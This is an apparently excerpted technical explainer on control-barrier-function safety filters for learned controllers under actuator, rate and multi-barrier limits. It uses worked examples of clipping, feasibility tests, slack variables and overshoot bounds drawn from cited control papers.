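The two methods agree until the nominal command exceeds 0.2. Above that value, any further increase in the network's command reaches the machine in full.

Suppose the nominal command and the command the filter requires both lie between −u_max and u_max. They can differ by as much as 2u_max, which happens when the network outputs full effort in one direction and the inequality requires full effort in the other. A bound c on the correction can therefore bind whenever c is less than 2u_max. When it binds, the applied command misses the required one by an amount that grows with the difference between the nominal and required commands, up to 2u_max − c. With c = u_max, the machine coasts if the network outputs full throttle when the inequality requires full braking.

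The same effect occurs in the car example at a state where clipping the total is harmless. At 70 m and 20 m/s, the inequality requires u ≤ −1.7 m/s². If the network proposes its maximum of 2.5 m/s², the correction is about −4.2 m/s². Clipping the correction to ±2.5 m/s² leaves an acceleration of zero, which violates the inequality by 3, although the brakes could have delivered the required braking.

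This error is also harder to notice than an overloaded actuator. In the first example, the QP has a solution and the applied command of −0.5 is only a quarter of the actuator's limit, so checking for saturation or checking that the command lies in U finds nothing wrong. Computing the deficit does reveal the problem, because the inequality requires −u ≥ 1.8 and the applied command gives −u = 0.5, which is 1.3 short.

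Raising the bound on the correction to 2u_max removes the error, as long as a final clip keeps the total within U. Subtracting 2u_max from any admissible nominal command already gives −u_max or less, so the final clip returns the same limit as it would for a larger correction. This requires the nominal command to be admissible. If a network without a squashing function outputs 5 where the inequality requires −1.8, the correction is −6.8. A bound of 4 cuts it to −4, so the machine receives 1. Clipping only the total, not the correction, avoids both problems.

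### When the inequality stops having a solution

Even with the total clipped and no deficit so far, the system may already be past saving, as the car is at 70 m from the wall. Agrawal and Panagou's small example, x' = x + u with u between −1 and 1 and h = 2 − x, is simple enough to follow all the way. With α(h) = h, the barrier inequality becomes

−x − u ≥ −(2 − x), or u ≤ 2 − 2x.

An admissible command satisfies this inequality when 2 − 2x ≥ −1, that is, when x ≤ 1.5. But above x = 1, even the strongest command gives x' = x − 1 > 0, so x keeps rising. Between 1 and 1.5, the filter therefore always finds an admissible command that satisfies the inequality, even though no sequence of commands can keep x below 2.

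The table follows a run that starts at x = 0.9, with a network that always proposes u = 1.

| Time | x | Filter's output | Applied after clipping | Deficit | Can any controller still keep x ≤ 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Only by applying −1 at once |
| 0.32 | 1.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | No |
| 0.79 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | No |
| 1.26 | 1.8 | −1.6 | −1.0 | 0.6 | No |
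| 1.48 | 2.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | No |

At the start, a command of −0.9 would have held the state where it was. The filter allowed 0.2, which satisfies the inequality, and a tenth of a time unit later no command within the actuator's limits could have saved the run. The first clip comes about 0.69 time units after that, at x = 1.5, so an engineer who looks for the cause there would be looking too late. From x = 1.5, under full effort, x − 1 = 0.5e^t, so x reaches 2 after another ln 2, or about 0.69, time units.

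With unlimited input, the same filter would have worked. Its output of 2 − 2x gives x' = 2 − x, so x approaches 2 and never crosses it. The filter lets the state move close to the boundary because its calculation assumes stronger commands will be available there.

Changing α moves the point at which the inequality loses its solution but does not bring it into line with what the actuator can hold. For α(h) = γh, an admissible command exists up to

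x = (2γ + 1)/(γ + 1),

and from that point the state takes ln((γ + 1)/γ) time units to leave the set under full effort. With γ = 10 the inequality has a solution up to x = 1.91, but the remaining time is only about 0.1. With γ = 0.1 it has a solution up to x = 1.09, and 2.4 time units remain. A large γ can therefore make a simulation look better, because the QP fails at fewer states, while giving less warning when it does fail. For every positive γ the inequality still has a solution at some states above x = 1. The barrier h = 1 − x, by contrast, works with the same actuator and the same α(h) = h, since u = −1 satisfies its inequality at every state up to x = 1.

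The balancing robot's filter similarly lost its solution partway through a run. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* designed the filter from linear equations and tested it on the full nonlinear equations with 16 variations of the model. Under the strong disturbance, 8 of the 16 runs ended with no admissible command that satisfied the barriers, after the filter had worked for at least 1.7 seconds in each. The cause was partly different, because the errors that the filter allowed for did not cover the nonlinear equations, but early success again did not guarantee that the filter would keep working.

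### The cruise-control comparison

Agrawal and Panagou also show the whole sequence in a more realistic simulation, where one car follows another moving at constant speed. The following car tries to reach a speed limit of 24 m/s while keeping the 1.8-second headway, and it can accelerate or brake at no more than 0.25 g, about 2.45 m/s². Their first controller, based on an earlier design by Ames and colleagues, solves a QP with the headway barrier h = d − 1.8v and α(h) = 2h but no input limits, then clips the solution to the allowed range. Their second controller includes the input limits in both the barrier and the QP.

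The clipped controller began to brake at 5.0 seconds and reached the limit at 5.9 seconds. From then on it could not brake hard enough, and the car left the safe set. The second controller began to brake at 2.9 seconds. Throughout the run, its QP had a solution and the car stayed inside the safe set.

Braking came too late because the inequality did not require it early enough. If the gap is closing at 10 m/s and we ignore drag, the inequality is −10 − 1.8u ≥ −2h, which requires no braking until h has fallen to 5 m. But even with the brakes fully on, h keeps falling until the closing speed is down to 4.4 m/s, by which time h has dropped by 6.4 m. Full braking from h = 5 m would therefore still break the headway rule.

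This result depends partly on the choice of α. With α(h) = 0.5h, the same filter would start to brake when h reaches 20 m. If the driver otherwise held a steady speed, the required braking would peak at about 1.9 m/s², so the car would stay safe without reaching its braking limit. Agrawal and Panagou compare one run of each controller, and a more cautious α might have kept the clipped controller safe in that run. The safety proof would still fail, because α has no influence at h = 0.

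Adding the input limits to the first controller's QP would not have restored the safety guarantee either. Because the car has a single input, a clipped command violates the barrier inequality only when every command within the limits does. The car left the safe set under clipping, so it must have passed through states where a QP with these limits and the same h and α would have had no solution.

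## Several actuators: clipping afterwards or optimising within the limits

With one actuator, clipping the filter's total output leaves a deficit only when no admissible command would have been safe, but with two it can leave a deficit even when one would have been. For example, suppose a machine has two actuators that each accept commands from −1 to 1, and is at a state where a = (2, 1) and b = 2.8. A unit of command to actuator 1 raises h twice as fast as a unit to actuator 2. The network's nominal command is (0, 0), so a·u is 0, short of the required 2.8.

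Without input limits, the filter takes the shortest step that reaches a·u = 2.8 and outputs (1.12, 0.56). Actuator 1 cannot deliver 1.12, so clipping reduces the command to (1, 0.56), which lowers a·u to 2.56. However, (1, 0.8) is within the limits and gives 2.8.

| Method | Command | a·u | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter without limits | (1.12, 0.56) | 2.80 | Not deliverable |
| Clip each actuator | (1, 0.56) | 2.56 | 0.24 |
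| Shrink the whole command until it fits | (1, 0.50) | 2.50 | 0.30 |
| Include the limits in the QP | (1, 0.80) | 2.80 | 0 |

Scaling down the whole command preserves the ratio between the actuators but does even worse than clipping, because it also reduces the effort from actuator 2, which was below its limit.

The size of the deficit follows a simple formula. If the nominal command is admissible, the filter's correction moves every actuator towards the limit that raises a·u, and it stops as soon as a·u equals b. Nothing is left over, so the deficit after clipping is

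D = Σ |a_i| e_i,

where e_i is the amount by which the filter's command for actuator i exceeds its limit. In the example, this is 2 × 0.12 = 0.24. Every clip of an actuator that affects h therefore leaves a deficit, however much effort the other actuators have in reserve.

With everything else fixed, clipping changes nothing up to b = 2.5. Between 2.5 and 3, a safe command exists, but clipping does not produce one. Above 3, no safe command exists, but clipping still does not apply full effort, whereas it would with a single actuator. At b = 4, for example, it gives (1, 0.8), although (1, 1) would leave a smaller deficit.

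Clipping remains exact when every barrier inequality involves only one actuator, because the one-input argument then applies to each actuator separately. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* extends this to barriers that act on fixed mixtures of the inputs, such as aileron and rudder combined in a set ratio. The mixtures must be independent, the actuator limits must be bounds on those same mixtures, and the QP's cost must not couple them. This result does not cover the two-actuator example, because the barrier there acts on the mixture 2u₁ + u₂ while the limits apply to u₁ and u₂ separately.

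### Testing for a safe command and redistributing the correction

The feasibility test of Autenrieb and colleagues compares b with M, the value of a·u with every actuator at its most helpful limit. Here M is 2 + 1 = 3, so a safe command exists when b = 2.8. The test is exact because each actuator contributes a separate term to a·u, so the sum is largest when every term is largest. The test does not depend on the nominal command, so even a badly trained network cannot make the QP unsolvable at a given state. A simulation that clips its commands can also use the test to find the cause of each deficit. If b exceeds M, the actuators are too weak to satisfy the barrier condition at that state. Otherwise, a safe command was available and clipping caused the deficit.

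To find the best safe command, Autenrieb and colleagues use a method that gives the excess of a saturated actuator to the others. It minimises ½Σ w_i(u_i − u_nom,i)², where a larger weight w_i makes it more expensive to change actuator i's command. It assumes that the nominal command is admissible and goes as follows:

1. If the nominal command satisfies the barrier inequality, return it. If b > M, report that no solution exists.
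2. Treat every actuator that affects h as free. Compute the multiplier λ, which is the remaining shortfall in a·u divided by the sum of a_i²/w_i over the free actuators. The shortfall counts the free actuators at their nominal commands and the fixed ones at their limits.
3. Set each free actuator to u_nom,i + λa_i/w_i.
4. If all of them are within their limits, stop. Otherwise fix those that are not at the limits they exceeded, and return to step 2 with the rest.

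In the example, with both weights equal to 1, the first pass gives λ = 2.8/5 = 0.56 and the trial command (1.12, 0.56). The algorithm fixes actuator 1 at its limit of 1, which contributes 2 to a·u and leaves 0.8 for actuator 2. The second pass gives λ = 0.8 and the command (1, 0.8), which is the exact solution of the bounded QP.

The first pass is the ordinary closed-form filter, so the method costs nothing extra when no limit binds. Each unsuccessful pass fixes at least one actuator, so n actuators need at most n passes. A machine with three actuators, a = (3, 2, 1), b = 5.7 and the same limits and weights needs all three:

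| Pass | λ | Trial command | Newly fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | (1.22, 0.81, 0.41) | Actuator 1 |
| 2 | 0.54 | (1, 1.08, 0.54) | Actuator 2 |
| 3 | 0.70 | (1, 1, 0.70) | None |

Clipping after the first pass would have given a·u of about 5.04, a deficit of 0.66.

The algorithm never has to release an actuator it has fixed, because λ only grows from one pass to the next and a larger λ pushes every actuator further towards its helpful limit. An actuator that exceeded its limit once would therefore do so again. This depends on having a single barrier inequality. Autenrieb and colleagues contrast this case with general control allocation, where the actuators must produce several forces or moments at once and an algorithm may have to free an actuator it saturated earlier.

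The weights determine which safe command the filter picks. With b = 2.8, the safe admissible commands in the two-actuator example form a small triangle with corners at (1, 1), (0.9, 1) and (1, 0.8), which covers 0.25% of the box. If the filter weights changes to actuator 1 four times as heavily as changes to actuator 2, the solution moves from (1, 0.8) to (0.9, 1).

### Clipping the nominal command first

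A network without a squashing function may output a command outside the limits. Clipping this nominal command before the filter makes it admissible, but can change the filter's output.

In the two-actuator example, with b now 0.6, suppose the network proposes (0, −2). The bounded QP returns (0.8, −1), the closest safe command within the limits. Actuator 2 stays at its lower limit, which is already above the proposed −2, and actuator 1 makes the whole correction. If the proposal is first clipped to (0, −1), the QP instead returns (0.64, −0.68). Both commands meet the inequality exactly, but clipping the proposal first moves actuator 2 off its lower limit, even though the network proposed a value below that limit.

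The choice therefore affects performance rather than safety. Which option is better depends on whether the amount by which an output exceeds the limit is meaningful. It is meaningful when a controller outputs −2 because the task requires twice the available force, but it may mean little when the output comes from a network whose raw outputs were never calibrated.

For inadmissible proposals, Autenrieb and colleagues give a second algorithm, which increases λ from zero while clipping each shifted command. An actuator may leave one limit and then reach the other, so the search has up to 2n breakpoints instead of n. For the proposal (0, −2), actuator 2 would leave its lower limit at λ = 1 and reach its upper limit at λ = 3. The filter's answer is at λ = 0.4, below both breakpoints.

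### Run times and failures near the limit

Autenrieb and colleagues tested both algorithms on 2,560 random problems with 4, 8, 16 or 32 actuators. A solution existed in 1,920 of them. In two thirds of those, b was equal to M or below it by about one part in ten billion. In the 640 problems without a solution, b was slightly above M. They compared the algorithms with two general-purpose QP solvers in MATLAB, an interior-point method, which approaches the solution through successive approximations, and an active-set method, which revises an estimate of which limits bind.

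With 32 actuators, the breakpoint algorithm took a median of 0.054 milliseconds and the redistribution algorithm 0.058, compared with 0.514 for the active-set solver and 0.524 for the interior-point solver. The redistribution figure covers only the problems with admissible nominal commands. Half a millisecond is already short for a controller that runs a hundred times a second, so the tenfold gain matters most on slow processors. For certified software, the fixed bound on the number of steps may matter more than the speed. On the largest problems, where the bound is 32 passes, redistribution never took more than 11.

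The breakpoint algorithm and the active-set solver handled all 1,920 solvable problems. The interior-point solver did not report success on seven, all close to b = M, and in five of these it could not compute a search direction. Margins this thin are far smaller than the error of any real model, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how often this would happen on a machine. But b approaches M when the machine needs nearly all its actuator capacity. If the program then treats a solver failure as proof that no safe command exists, it may give up on a state it could still handle.

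Autenrieb and colleagues propose telling the cases apart by checking the computed command with interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors and returns guaranteed bounds. If the check cannot confirm the command, the program tries the command that sets every actuator to its most helpful limit. If neither command can be confirmed, the program reports that no solution exists only if a guaranteed upper bound on M − b is negative. Otherwise, it records the case as unresolved.

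### Rate limits as a box

To put rate limits into the filter, let u_prev be the previous command, T the sampling period, and r_min,i and r_max,i the slowest and fastest allowed rates of change, with r_min,i usually negative. The change in command, v = u − u_prev, must then lie in the box

max{u_min,i − u_prev,i, T r_min,i} ≤ v_i ≤ min{u_max,i − u_prev,i, T r_max,i},

and the barrier inequality becomes a·v ≥ b − a·u_prev. With v_nom = u_nom − u_prev as the nominal change, the problem has the same form as before, so the same test and algorithms apply.

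The new box can be much smaller. Suppose the previous command in the two-actuator example was (0.95, 0.3), and each actuator can change by at most 0.1 per step. Actuator 1 can rise by only 0.05 before reaching its limit, and actuator 2 can rise by 0.1. The largest possible a·u for this step is therefore 2.4, which is less than the required b = 2.8, even though (1, 0.8) satisfies the inequality and lies within the ordinary limits. If a and b stay the same, the machine reaches (1, 0.8) on the fifth step and violates the inequality on the first four.

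In a flight-control simulation in *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* (2025), the rate limits were tighter than the deflection limits, which caused no difficulty. The pilot commanded an angle of attack of 20 degrees, and the filter had to keep the actual angle at or below 15. (The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a wing stalls if it grows too large.) With the higher-order barrier's two gains set to 3 and 5, the filter intervened so abruptly that the control surface reached its rate limit and the QP was close to having no solution. With gains of 2 and 1, the filter kept the aircraft within the constraint and the control surface did not reach its rate limit.

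Autenrieb and colleagues ran a similar test with four control surfaces and both kinds of limit in the filter. Their model is

α' = q, q' = −0.9q + c·u,

where α is here the angle of attack, q the pitch rate, u the four deflections, and c = (0.75, 0.65, −0.55, −0.70) the effect of each surface. The constraint is α ≤ 0.24 radians, about 14 degrees. As the deflections first appear in the second derivative of h = 0.24 − α, the filter uses a higher-order barrier, with gains 2 and 3, and the inequality is

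−c·u ≥ 4.1q − 6h.

Each surface can deflect by up to 0.5 radians and move at up to 2 radians per second. From neutral, full deflection of all four changes the pitch acceleration by about 1.3 rad/s². In one sampling period of 0.01 seconds, the surfaces can move only 0.02 radians each, which changes the pitch acceleration by about 0.05 rad/s².

Between 3 and 14 seconds the controller aimed for an angle of attack of 0.39 radians, far above the limit. Without the filter, the angle rose to about 0.412. With the filter, it approached 0.24 and did not exceed it at any recorded time. All 2,200 QPs had solutions, and the filter changed the command in 1,088 of them. The rate limits became active during the fast parts of the manoeuvre. The experiment supports optimising within the limits, but it does not measure the advantage over clipping the filter's output afterwards, because the comparison run had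 no filter.

### What a solution at every sample leaves open

Autenrieb and colleagues state that their guarantees concern single states and do not automatically make the closed loop safe, either at later samples or between them. The invariance theorem's Lipschitz condition on the command also becomes harder to meet near b = M. In the two-actuator example, raising b by 0.1 moves actuator 2 by 0.02 while both actuators are free, but by 0.1 once actuator 1 has saturated. If actuator 2 were ten times weaker, with a₂ = 0.1, the same change in b would then move it by 1, so small errors in the state estimate could cause large swings in the command. Autenrieb and colleagues establish the Lipschitz property only in regions where the set of saturated actuators stays the same and the free actuators have enough influence on h.

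### Several barriers that share the same actuators

Most machines have more than one constraint, and each adds an inequality to the QP. *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (Mousavi, Tan and Ames, 2026) points out that the definition of a CBF applies to each function separately, so it does not ensure compatibility, meaning that some single command satisfies all the inequalities at once.

If a second barrier in the two-actuator example requires u₂ ≤ 0.5, no admissible input satisfies both inequalities. The original one, 2u₁ + u₂ ≥ 2.8, then requires u₁ ≥ 1.15, which is beyond the limit. Without input limits, (1.15, 0.5) would satisfy both. The single-barrier test does not detect this conflict, because each inequality has admissible solutions on its own.

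This is why compatibility results for unlimited inputs do not apply when inputs are limited. In *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025) prove that upper and lower bounds on several outputs, such as a drone's height and tilt, are always compatible if the inputs can steer those outputs independently. They note that the result does not account for input bounds.

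Closed-form corrections also become less reliable, even without actuator limits. One shortcut is to make the smallest correction that satisfies, with equality, the inequalities the nominal command violates. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (2026) shows that the result may differ from the QP's solution, and gives a test for when the two match. For example, if the inequalities are u₁ ≥ 1 and u₂ ≥ u₁ − 0.5, the nominal command (0, 0) violates only the first. Correcting that alone gives (1, 0), which violates the second. The QP's solution is (1, 0.5).

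An exact test at a given state computes the joint margin, the largest amount by which one admissible command can satisfy all the inequalities simultaneously:

max over u in U of min over i of (a_i·u − b_i),

where a_i and b_i now belong to barrier i. If the margin is negative, the barriers are incompatible at that state. For the two inequalities above it is −0.15, reached at (1, 0.65), whereas their separate margins are 0.2 and 1.5. For a box of limits, this calculation is a small linear program.

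*Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2022) uses this margin to check a whole region before the machine runs. Its algorithm divides the region into cells, computes the margin at each centre, and uses bounds on how fast the inequalities change to decide whether a positive margin there guarantees compatibility throughout the cell. If it does not, the algorithm subdivides the cell. For a system with two states, two inputs and limits of ±3, the algorithm confirmed compatibility in 169 seconds. With limits of ±2, it found an incompatible state in 23 seconds. At that state, the barrier for the outer edge of the safe region cannot be satisfied even on its own, because it requires about 5.96 and the actuators can supply only 5.6. A negative joint margin therefore does not prove that the barriers conflict with each other.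 The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method suits only small systems.

Finding a safe input at a few states does not guarantee that one exists at the states between them. In an example by Mousavi and colleagues, a single input u between 0 and 10 must satisfy u ≥ x and (x − 4)²u ≤ 10 − x. An input of 0.5 works at x = 0, and an input of 3 works at x = 3. At x = 1.5 no input works, because u would have to be at least 1.5 and at most 1.36. Mousavi and colleagues prove that checking the corners of a region is enough if, among other conditions, the coefficients of u are constant, as they are for linear systems with linear barriers. Blending the safe inputs at the corners then gives a safe input at every state between them.

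### Acting before the barriers conflict

A positive joint margin can become negative within one sampling period. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, show this with a simulated drone that must stay within 500 m of two fixed communication points, 200 m apart. Its acceleration limit is 2 m/s² along each of two axes. The drone starts 450 m from both points, flying away from them at 20.45 m/s, and its task controller commands full outward acceleration. The joint margin is about 12 m/s², so the QP leaves the command unchanged, and half a second later the margin has fallen to −0.19.

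By then each barrier requires the drone to accelerate towards that barrier's communication point at about 2.14 m/s². The drone could reach 2.39 m/s² towards either point alone by using both axes. But accelerating sideways towards one point means accelerating away from the other, so it can reach at most 1.95 m/s² towards both at once.

Yang and He's remedy is to predict the margin one step ahead. Their controller computes nine commands, ranging from the ordinary filter's output to the command with the largest present margin, and predicts the joint margin after each. It picks the command closest to the ordinary output whose predicted margin reaches a chosen threshold, or the one with the largest predicted margin if none does. The QP then uses this as its nominal command. In the example, the controller moves three eighths of the way towards the command with the largest present margin and keeps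 a margin of 1.46 after the step.

They also simulated four drones that had to reach a vessel while keeping certain pairs within 850 m of each other and all of them at least 10 m apart. In an easy version, both the ordinary and predictive filters completed all 20 runs, and the predictive filter never intervened. With the vessel farther away, the ordinary filter's QP became infeasible about 32 seconds into every run, while the predictive filter completed all 20. It began intervening one to two seconds before the ordinary filter failed.

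The difference is clear, but it was tested under a narrow range of conditions. The 20 runs started from one arrangement, with positions varied by at most 2 m along each axis, and the simulation included no disturbances. In the score of 0 out of 20, a run counted as a failure when the QP had no solution, not when the drones broke a limit. When the ordinary filter failed, the critical pair was still 825 to 832 m apart, and Yang and He did not test what a fallback command would have done from there. Their own controller looks only one sample ahead, so it too could reach a state where none of its nine commands keeps the margin positive.

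## What slack variables and error bounds still guarantee

Yang and He counted a run as failed once the QP had no solution, but a drone in flight still needs a command at that moment. Many filters supply one with a slack variable s, which relaxes the barrier inequality at a price:

minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² + λs² over u and s, subject to a·u + s ≥ b, s ≥ 0 and u in U.

This problem always has a solution, because any admissible command satisfies the inequality once s is large enough. The slack does not relax the actuator limits, so the command must still satisfy them. In the filter of *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), for example, the slack appears in the barrier conditions but not in the input constraint.

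For the car 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the barrier constraint requires b = 8 and full braking supplies 4.5, so the slack s must be at least 3.5. If the slack penalty λ is large, the filter brakes fully and s is exactly 3.5. If λ is small, the filter may brake less than it can. With a nominal command of 1 m/s² and λ = 0.1, it brakes at only 1.1 m/s², because the objective penalizes the larger violation less than it would penalize harder braking. Full braking requires λ of at least 0.28.

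A squared penalty also leaves some slack even when none is needed. At 70 m, braking at 1.7 m/s² would satisfy the inequality, but with λ = 10 the filter brakes slightly less and leaves a slack of 0.07. A larger λ reduces this slack without eliminating it, while a linear penalty Ks eliminates it, here for any K above about 1.5. With a quadratic penalty, a program that counts every step with s > 0 as a failure of the actuators therefore needs a small threshold instead of zero.

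With several actuators, a heavily penalised slack leaves a smaller deficit than clipping. In the two-actuator example with b = 4, the deficit is 1 with the slack and 1.2 with clipping. With several barriers, the slack weights determine how much each barrier condition is violated. For the conflicting requirements 2u₁ + u₂ ≥ 2.8 and u₂ ≤ 0.5, equal and heavy weights give (1, 0.65), which violates both by 0.15. Equal weights are a poor choice if the first barrier prevents a collision and the second protects comfort.

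### A solver that always returns an answer

*Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that slack guarantees that the QP has a solution, but not that the solution is safe. When the actuators are too weak, the solver returns success instead of the error it would return without slack. The only trace of the problem is a positive slack value, which many programs never log.

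If the designer leaves the actuator limits out of the QP, the slack does not measure the deficit caused by clipping. In that case, the slack at 60 m is zero, and the deficit of 3.5 appears only after the command is clipped.

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, put a filter with slack and input limits behind a network trained by soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They work in discrete time, where the barrier condition is

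h(x_next) ≥ (1 − η)h(x),

with η between 0 and 1. A smaller η lets h shrink less per step. They add a margin for errors in their learned model, and they report how often the slack is positive separately from how often the system leaves the safe set.

One of their tasks is a simulated two-legged walker with a speed limit. They report that with η = 0.5, the actuators were unable to satisfy the barrier condition on most steps. The solver still returned a command each time, and the walker earned a reward of 3,405, not far below the 3,803 of the same algorithm without a filter. However, it broke the speed limit on 84.5 per cent of steps, compared with 77.8 per cent without a filter. There is no sign that the filter helped, but the η = 0.5 result comes from a single training run, so it does not establish that the filter did harm.

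In this result, the filter changed the command on only 6.2 per cent of steps. This is odd because a heavy penalty should push the actuators towards their limits whenever the condition cannot be met. One explanation may be that the commands had little effect on the barrier in the learned model, since Kushwaha and Biron warn that a simple speed barrier may not suit the walker's actions.

Positive slack does not always lead to a violation. In one simulated task, a quadrotor had to follow a path while staying above a minimum height. The filter needed slack during aggressive manoeuvres, but the quadrotor was below the minimum height on only 0.4 per cent of steps, compared with 12.5 per cent without the filter. The filter may need very little slack if the barrier already accounts for the actuator limits. *V-OCBF* (2025), which learns a barrier with these limits included, reports slack close to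 zero throughout its experiments.

### The 2019 filter and its lemma

A violated inequality rules out the original proof, but a weaker one may survive. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, give the conditions. Their filter takes the action u_RL proposed by the learned policy and computes a correction c:

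minimise ‖c‖ + Kε over c and ε, subject to

h(x_next) ≥ (1 − η)h(x) − ε,

u_min ≤ u_RL + c ≤ u_max.

Here x_next is the predicted state after one step under the command u_RL + c, and ε is the slack. The weight K is very large, for example 10¹². The published formula does not state that ε ≥ 0, but the filter needs this condition. Without it, the penalty would reward negative slack and drive the actuators to full effort even in safe states.

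The limits apply to the sum of the action and the correction, so the filter avoids the error caused by clipping the correction alone.

Cheng and colleagues do not assume an exact model. They learn the difference between a rough model and the real motion with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty, and they require the barrier condition to hold for the worst case within a confidence band. Their guarantees therefore hold with a probability, 1 − δ. Their Lemma 1 has two parts:

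1. If the problem has a solution with ε = 0 at every state where h ≥ 0, that set is forward invariant.
2. If the slack is at most ε_max at every state where h ≥ −ε_max/η, that larger set is forward invariant.

The proof of the second part takes one line. Adding ε_max/η to both sides of the relaxed condition gives

h(x_next) + ε_max/η ≥ (1 − η)(h(x) + ε_max/η),

which is the ordinary barrier condition for the function h + ε_max/η. If that function starts non-negative, it stays non-negative.

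Cheng and colleagues define ε_max as the largest slack on the original set, but the second part of the lemma also requires it to bound the slack at every state in the larger set. That includes states the designer never meant the system to visit, where the actuators may be even less adequate. A designer who measures ε_max only on the original set and divides by η may therefore underestimate the largest possible violation.

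Cheng and colleagues say that their filter provides "graceful degradation", a small deviation from the safe set, when actuator limits make safety impossible. That claim depends on the second condition, which the filter does not ensure. They acknowledge that they assume a safe set that some controller can keep invariant, and that such sets are hard to compute. Their simulated pendulum and cars never left the safe set, so those runs did not test the second part.

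A band that covers the error with 95 per cent confidence at one step gives a much weaker guarantee over a thousand steps. Kushwaha and Biron work through a similar case with two barriers and 1,000 steps. If the chances of an uncovered error are added up across barriers and steps, keeping the total below 2 per cent requires a chance of at most one in 100,000 for each barrier at each step.

### The bound in continuous time

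Suppose that α(h) = γh and that the deficit never exceeds ε. Then

h' ≥ −γh − ε.

Let z = h + ε/γ. Its rate of change is the same as that of h, so z' ≥ −γz, and z cannot fall below z(0)e^(−γt). In terms of h,

h(t) ≥ (h(0) + ε/γ)e^(−γt) − ε/γ.

Therefore, if the system starts in a safe state, with h(0) ≥ 0, h never falls below −ε/γ. The bound on the deficit has to hold only where h ≥ −ε/γ, because the system must cross the edge of this larger set to leave it, and the inequality above applies until then.

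The discrete and continuous versions agree for short steps. In a step of T seconds, γ corresponds to η = γT and a deficit of ε corresponds to a slack of about εT, so the ratio of slack to η is about ε/γ. With γ = 0.5 per second and steps of 20 milliseconds, η is 0.01, a deficit of 3.5 m/s becomes a slack of 0.07 m, and both versions allow a violation of up to 7 m.

At the edge of the larger set, where h = −ε/γ, the original barrier inequality requires h to rise at a rate of at least ε. If h' falls short of that rate by at most ε, then h' ≥ 0. By Nagumo's theorem, the actuators must achieve this at the edge to keep the larger set invariant. Slack therefore cannot create a guarantee that the actuators are too weak to provide, and at best the bound identifies a larger set that they can keep invariant.

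For the car, no such set exists. With the brakes fully on, h changes at a rate of 4.5 − v at any distance, so above 4.5 m/s it falls no matter how far the designer moves the edge. If a car started exactly on the headway rule at 20 m/s and braked fully, h would fall by 48 m before the car was slow enough for h to stop falling. The wall is only 36 m away, so the car would hit it first.

### Two systems with the same constraint

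Two small systems show both outcomes. Each has the constraint x ≤ 2, with h = 2 − x and γ = 1. The second is Agrawal and Panagou's example, in which no controller can keep x from exceeding 2 once it is above 1.

| | x' = −x + 3 + u, with u between −0.5 and 0.5 | x' = x + u, with u between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier inequality | u ≤ −1 | u ≤ 2 − 2x |
| Most helpful command | −0.5 | −1 |
| Least deficit at x = 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
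| Least deficit at x = 2 + ε | 0.5 | 1 + 2ε |
| Smallest ε that covers the larger set | 0.5 | None |
| Motion from x = 2 under full effort | Approaches 2.5 | Grows without limit |

In the first system, the actuator can deliver only half of what the inequality requires, and the shortfall is 0.5 at every state. The larger set is therefore x ≤ 2.5. This bound is exact, because under full effort x' = 2.5 − x, so the state approaches 2.5 without crossing it. The actuator cannot enforce the original constraint x ≤ 2, since x still rises at a rate of 0.5 at x = 2, but a designer who can tolerate 2.5 still has a proof of safety. Tightening the constraint to x ≤ 1.5 would not keep the state at or below 2, because the actuator cannot stop it from drifting up to 2.5.

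A larger γ does not reduce the overshoot. It makes ε/γ smaller for a given deficit, but it also makes the inequality stricter outside the original set. With γ = 2, the deficit at x = 2.5 is 1, so ε/γ is again 0.5.

In the second system, a state that starts at 2 under full effort reaches 3 after 0.69 time units and 10 after 2.2. Someone who checked only the original set, where the largest deficit is 1, would wrongly conclude that x stays at or below 3. The check fails because the deficit at x = 2 + ε is 1 + 2ε, which is larger than ε for every positive ε. Changing γ does not help.

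The two cases differ in how fast the deficit grows outside the set. Suppose it is D₀ on the boundary, grows by k for each unit that h falls below zero, and is no larger inside. At h = −r it is D₀ + kr, and the bound needs this to be at most γr. This is possible only if k < γ, and the smallest overshoot it covers is then

r = D₀/(γ − k).

The first system has D₀ = 0.5 and k = 0, which gives r = 0.5. The second has k = 2, which is twice γ.

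### The missing command as a disturbance

Input-to-state safety, a branch of barrier theory, gives similar bounds for a machine that receives a slightly different command from the one its controller sent. In *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, Kolathaya and Ames (2018) write the applied command as k(x) + d(t), where k(x) is the controller's command and d is a disturbance whose size never exceeds δ. The constraint set is input-to-state safe if a larger set, h ≥ −ρ(δ), is forward invariant, where ρ is an increasing function with ρ(0) = 0. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (2025) explains this as the size of the disturbance bounding the largest violation.

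A set that is safe without disturbances can still lack this property. Kolathaya and Ames give the example x' = −x + x²u, again with h = 2 − x. With u = 0, the state never crosses 2. With a constant disturbance of 1 added to u, a state that starts at 2 grows without limit, which by the equation takes about 0.69 time units. The disturbance is multiplied by x², so even a small error in the command has a large effect on the motion when x is large.

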